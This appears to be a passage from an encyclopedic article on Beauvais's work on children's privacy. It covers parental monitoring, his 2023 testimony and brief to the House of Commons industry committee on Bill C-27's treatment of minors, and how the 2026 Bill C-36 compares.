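Their argument about companies is convincing, but it does not settle whether the father in Toronto should see his daughter's messages. A government could ban targeted advertising to children and still let parents read everything. Most of Beauvais's publications about platforms concern what companies do with data, while his thesis is about what parents can see.

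The evidence on that question is weaker. Citron and Waldman cite research that links monitoring apps to more online victimisation among teenagers, but parents may install the apps because their child is already in trouble. Their examples show that disclosure can lead to violence but don't establish how often this happens.

Beauvais also contributed to a symposium that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, held in September 2024. In *The Kids Are Online*, Luria and Bhatia (2025) report participants' concerns that parental controls "may hurt more than they help", especially for children who go online for information they cannot safely ask for at home. Participants also pointed out that age checks can have the same effect, because a child who does not hold her own identity document has to ask a parent for it. The organisers did not attribute comments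 to individuals, so these may not be Beauvais's views.

### The case for parental oversight

Parents usually know their child much better than a company does, and are more likely to care what happens to her. If a stranger is pressuring a 13-year-old to send photographs, a parent can talk to her that evening, call the police or take her to a doctor. A duty of secrecy might prevent the parent from finding out in time. It would also give a company more power over the family, and a company that profits from children's attention may prefer less parental oversight.

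Beauvais's own work supports parts of this case. The genomics paper says that children have a right to their parents' guidance, and that too much intervention could deprive them of it. The video game comments cite a study finding that young people's understanding of data collection does not mature until about 20. This is a good reason not to rely on a teenager's consent to tracking, but she may still understand what will happen if her father reads a particular message.

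Many parents seem to monitor their children less as the children get older. In a Microsoft survey that Citron and Waldman cite, 90% of parents said they tried to monitor children aged 6 to 12, but only 40% said the same about teenagers. A legal duty could likewise change with age, requiring little or no secrecy for young children and much more for a 16-year-old looking for information about contraception.

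Such a duty would face political and legal opposition. In 2023, Utah legislators considered a bill to let parents secretly monitor their children's social media accounts. In Canada, the argument has mostly been about schools. *The Child’s Right to Privacy From Their Parents* (Couture, 2025) describes proposals in five provinces for more parental involvement when a pupil uses a different name or pronoun.

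American courts also recognise parents' constitutional right to direct their children's upbringing. Citron, in *Youth Privacy's Constitutional Reckoning*, argues that this right is a poor basis for youth privacy law because parents won it in disputes over passing on their religious beliefs, not over protecting data from companies. That argument is good when a company wants to collect a child's data, but less persuasive when the law requires a company to keep a child's secrets from her parents, which is much closer to the original disputes.

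The hardest cases involve a teenager who is in danger and does not want her parents to know. A company might warn them that she is at risk of suicide without showing them the rest of her messages, but even the warning could reveal something that makes home unsafe. Beauvais does not say in his public descriptions of his thesis what a platform should do in such cases.

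## Advice to Parliament on Bill C-27

Beauvais and Leslie Regan Shade sent the House of Commons industry committee a brief on how Bill C-27 treated children, and Beauvais testified by video on 23 November 2023. He was then a doctoral candidate and a Schwartz Reisman fellow, but he told the committee he was speaking in a personal capacity.

### The three parts of the bill

The federal government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first part, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the private-sector law passed in 2000. Under PIPEDA, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate a company and recommend changes but cannot fine it. The CPPA would have allowed fines of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. It would still have relied mainly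 on consent, with new exceptions for ordinary business activities and for a company's "legitimate interests".

The second part would have set up a tribunal to impose the fines and hear appeals against the Commissioner's decisions. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risk of harm and biased results, and to publish a plain description of how they used the systems. As introduced, AIDA left much of the detail to later regulations, including which systems counted as high-impact.

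Beauvais and Shade wrote only about the CPPA. In their article for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, they welcomed its mention of children, since PIPEDA does not mention them. The CPPA classed minors' personal information as sensitive, so companies would have had to take more care over how they secured it and how long they kept it. A minor could also have had data deleted in some cases where a company could refuse an adult. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, called the youth provisions the bill's "biggest legacy", but Beauvais and Shade thought they needed more work.

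### Who counts as a minor

Beauvais first asked the committee for definitions, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). The CPPA used the word "minor" without giving an age, and the age of majority is 18 or 19, depending on the province. Another witness, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, argued that Parliament could do much for children in a privacy law, which some people doubted because provinces set the age of majority. The witness reasoned that the CPPA rested on the federal power over trade and that many federal laws already protect children.

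The bill was also unclear about what happens to children's data when they grow up. A game company that collects a 12-year-old's chat messages may still have them when she is 25. Beauvais wanted such messages to remain sensitive information, with the same safeguards. He and Shade also wanted any company relying on a parent's consent to ask the child for her own consent when she reaches adulthood. This is stricter than the opt-out he and Knoppers had suggested for research data, because a company that got no reply would have to stop using the data.

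Capacity is harder to define. The CPPA would have let minors exercise their own rights if they were "capable of doing so", but it did not define this or let the government define it by regulation, so each company would have had to decide for itself. Beauvais asked Parliament to define capacity but did not propose a definition. He and Shade had already written that there was little research on whether children can consent to data processing online.

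Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG who testified at the same meeting, made a more concrete proposal. He wanted companies to get a parent's consent for children under 14, the age in Quebec's privacy law, and to consider legal capacity as well as the age of majority for older children. A fixed age won't match every child's understanding, but a company with millions of users can apply it. The company probably couldn't assess each child individually.

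### Checking age and parental consent

A company that treats children differently has to know which users are children. If it relies on parental consent, it also has to know that the adult who consents is the child's parent. Beauvais wanted the law to say when companies must check and to limit how they do it. He warned that verification can be "highly intrusive, unreliable and insecure" and that it threatens the free expression of all Internet users. Adults have to prove their age too, and some will avoid a site about a sensitive subject if they must first identify themselves. In his five-minute statement, he did not say which methods the law should allow.

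Guilmain saw the same problem from the companies' side. The bill had no test for whether a service was aimed at children, so he expected companies to ask everyone's age, collecting more data under a bill meant to protect privacy. A narrow test would reduce those checks but miss the general services that many children use. In its *Children's Privacy Code Exploratory Consultation*, the Canadian Bar Association prefers a broad test that covers any service children could reasonably be expected to use.

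In his last recommendation, Beauvais asked the committee not to use strong protections for children as an excuse for weak ones for adults. Although he did not present it as a solution to the problem of finding out users' ages, it partly is one, because a company that gives everyone strong privacy settings has less need to know which users are children.

Parliament has since considered bills that depend much more heavily on age checks. Senate Bill S-209, which would restrict children's access to online pornography, includes the kind of limit Beauvais asked for. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the bill requires the government to ensure that any approved age-checking method meets a list of privacy criteria, whereas an earlier version only required the government to consider them.

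Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would ban children under 16 from social media. The Justice Centre (2026), a Calgary legal advocacy group that opposes the bill, argues that the ban will force every Canadian to show identification, go through age verification or both. How intrusive the checks are will depend on the methods companies use, but companies can't enforce the ban without some way of telling a 15-year-old from an adult.

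### A children's design code

A children's design code sets standards for online products that young people use. California's, for example, requires the highest privacy settings by default for users under 18, although a federal judge had blocked it on free speech grounds two months before the hearing. The CPPA required much less of companies. Those offering services aimed at minors had to explain their data practices in plain language suited to the minors' age. Beauvais and Shade objected that this told children what would happen to their data without making the product any better for them.

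The bill appeared to let the Privacy Commissioner write a design code but did not require it. UK law had required the regulator there to write one. Beauvais wanted the same duty in Canada, with young people meaningfully involved in the drafting. He also told the committee that there was no evidence anyone had consulted young people about the bill itself, and urged members to consult them.

He thought a code would help businesses too, as a "starter manual" for designing products for children. But a code can only fill in the details of duties already in the law, so he also wanted strong protections in the act.

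In 2025, without waiting for a new act, the Commissioner's office consulted the public on a children's privacy code. In a joint response, the 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's digital rights charity, argued that manipulative design is significantly more common in products aimed at children and that technology companies deliberately use it to extract data.

### Answers to members' questions

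Section 12 of the CPPA allowed companies to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even when someone had consented. Under the similar rule in PIPEDA, the Commissioner has declared some uses off limits in almost all cases, such as profiling that leads to unlawful discrimination. Yet the bill did not allow fines for breaking section 12. When a member asked whether the Commissioner had enough tools, Beauvais said fines should cover section 12 violations, because the purpose of using data is central to whether the use is legitimate.

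He also said that political parties should be subject to data protection law, since campaigns now depend on large amounts of personal data. If the law interfered with campaigning in some specific way, Parliament could write a narrow exception, as data protection laws often do for journalism.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, objected to the exception for legitimate interests, which would let a company use data without consent if its interest outweighed "any potential adverse effect" on the person. Perkins read this as permission to harm people. Beauvais replied that data protection always involves weighing interests, and that a ban on any use that might harm anyone would treat privacy as absolute, which he thought unreasonable. He suggested the minister could set conditions to protect vulnerable users.

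That would leave an important protection to rules that did not yet exist. Guilmain had warned against this in his opening statement, calling it "a recipe for delays and uncertainty". He said Quebec's regulator considered it impossible to anonymise data because the government had not yet issued the regulations for it.

Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked how Canada could stay consistent with President Biden's executive order on AI. Beauvais said that putting more of the rules in delegated legislation, which ministers can change without a new act, would create an opportunity for "some type of harmonization". He added that deciding what belonged in the act itself was tricky. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Canadian rules written to match it would soon have needed changing.

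The analysis of AIDA came from Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, not from Beauvais. Goldfarb thought the act's definition of AI was so broad that it could cover an employer who sorts job applicants by whether their test scores are above average. He also worried that AI would be judged against perfection instead of against people, so that the maker of a self-driving car could be liable even if the car caused far fewer injuries than human drivers.

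### The cost to business

Goldfarb's main warning about the CPPA was that protecting privacy has drawbacks. He said that the GDPR had reduced innovation where regulators enforced it and had helped the largest companies, particularly in advertising technology. A large company can easily afford lawyers to interpret a new law, while a start-up may struggle. He was especially concerned that companies would have to pay for the Commissioner's audits even when the audits found nothing wrong.

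He still thought the bill struck a good balance, partly because customers will not trust companies without some regulation. He was concerned about making it stricter, as Beauvais wanted to do for children. But his evidence for this concern was about the GDPR as a whole and does not show what a children's code would cost. Clear standards might even save a small company money if it would otherwise have to pay a lawyer to work out what "sensitive" means for a 13-year-old.

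Guilmain cited figures on compliance from Quebec, where most of a strict new privacy law had taken effect two months earlier. His firm and the Interactive Advertising Bureau of Canada, an industry group, had surveyed more than 100 organisations and found that 69% wanted more clarity and 52% lacked the resources they needed. He asked for Bill C-27 to take effect at least three years after it passed, and for a business's duties to depend on how much data it held and how sensitive that data was. He said a convenience store should not need a privacy officer, but a company of 20 people building an AI model with health data might.

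Guilmain and Beauvais disagreed most clearly about advertising. Beauvais and Shade had suggested banning companies from profiling minors, or banning behavioural advertising altogether. Guilmain, who has two young children, said he would rather they saw advertisements tailored to children than advertisements for alcohol. A company can avoid showing alcohol advertisements to children without tracking what each child does online, although it may need to know roughly how old they are.

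### The child's best interests

Beauvais asked for the best interests of the child to be a fundamental principle of the act. Companies would have had to consider those interests when deciding why to collect data, whom to give it to and how long to keep it. Guilmain also favoured the principle, because it can adapt to new technology and because companies in Europe have to document how they apply it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada included it in the second of its 15 recommendations on the bill.

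The government had already moved a little in this direction. On 3 October 2023, Champagne wrote to the committee that he was considering amending section 12 and the preamble, which sets out the law's aims, to address children's data. A witness at another meeting, recorded on openparliament.ca, had told the committee in her brief that these amendments would not be enough.

In April 2024, the committee debated a Conservative amendment that would put the child's best interests in the preamble. Courts can use a preamble to interpret an act, but it does not by itself impose duties on companies, so the amendment offered less than Beauvais had requested. On 10 April, Brad Vis, a Conservative member, defended the idea while acknowledging "push-back" from the government on the wording, according to the House of Commons transcript. Members also considered removing the phrase.

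Much of the debate was about what "best interests" would mean to a company. One member read out advice that provincial law generally uses the term for matters such as guardianship and parenting time, according to openparliament.ca. Perkins asked whether company lawyers could look to court decisions from other countries. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the Privacy Commissioner could publish an opinion on the meaning. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, said he thought so, openparliament.ca records.

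The worry about vagueness is reasonable, because a game company choosing default settings for millions of children can't hear evidence about each child as a family court judge does. Detailed guidance would help, which is a good reason to combine the principle with a design code, as Beauvais proposed.

The wording never became law because Bill C-27 was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and all three of its parts lapsed.

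### Bill C-36

The government tried again on 15 June 2026, when Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36. The law firm Osler's guide, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), describes the bill as substantially similar to the CPPA. The bill includes no separate tribunal and no successor to AIDA. The Government of Canada (2026) nonetheless calls it a cornerstone of its national AI strategy. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, that strategy favours targeted laws over a general AI act.

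The new bill closely matches two of Beauvais's recommendations. It defines a child as anyone under 18 and allows fines for using data for inappropriate purposes, which section 12 still covers. It also partly adopts a third by requiring the regulator to consider children's best interests whenever it uses its powers. This requirement is stronger than a line in a preamble, but it does not directly require companies to put children's interests first.

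Little has changed on other points. Federal political parties remain largely outside the law. Children can still exercise their own rights if they are "capable", and Osler's summary of the protections for children doesn't mention a definition of that word, rules on checking age or a mandatory design code. Organisations could submit voluntary codes of practice for approval. A new commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, which leaves some doubt about who would finish or enforce his children's code.

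None of this shows that Beauvais influenced the bill. The Privacy Commissioner and other witnesses had also asked for the best-interests principle, and Michelle Gordon, a privacy lawyer at the same hearing, had asked for a definition of "minor".

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has already opposed Bill C-36's definition of a child. It argued in a September filing that the age of 18 conflicts with the GDPR and American law and could keep teenagers off useful services. The comparison is a little misleading, because the American act and the GDPR's rule on children's consent use lower ages mainly to decide when a parent must agree, and the bill does not expressly require parental consent. A 16-year-old could therefore have extra protection without needing a parent's permission.

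But companies might still exclude teenagers to avoid the legal risk of holding their data. Beauvais would have reason to take that seriously, since he told the committee that digital technologies are vital to children's participation in society. The bill had not begun its second-reading debate by late August, and Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn session to determine whether it would pass.
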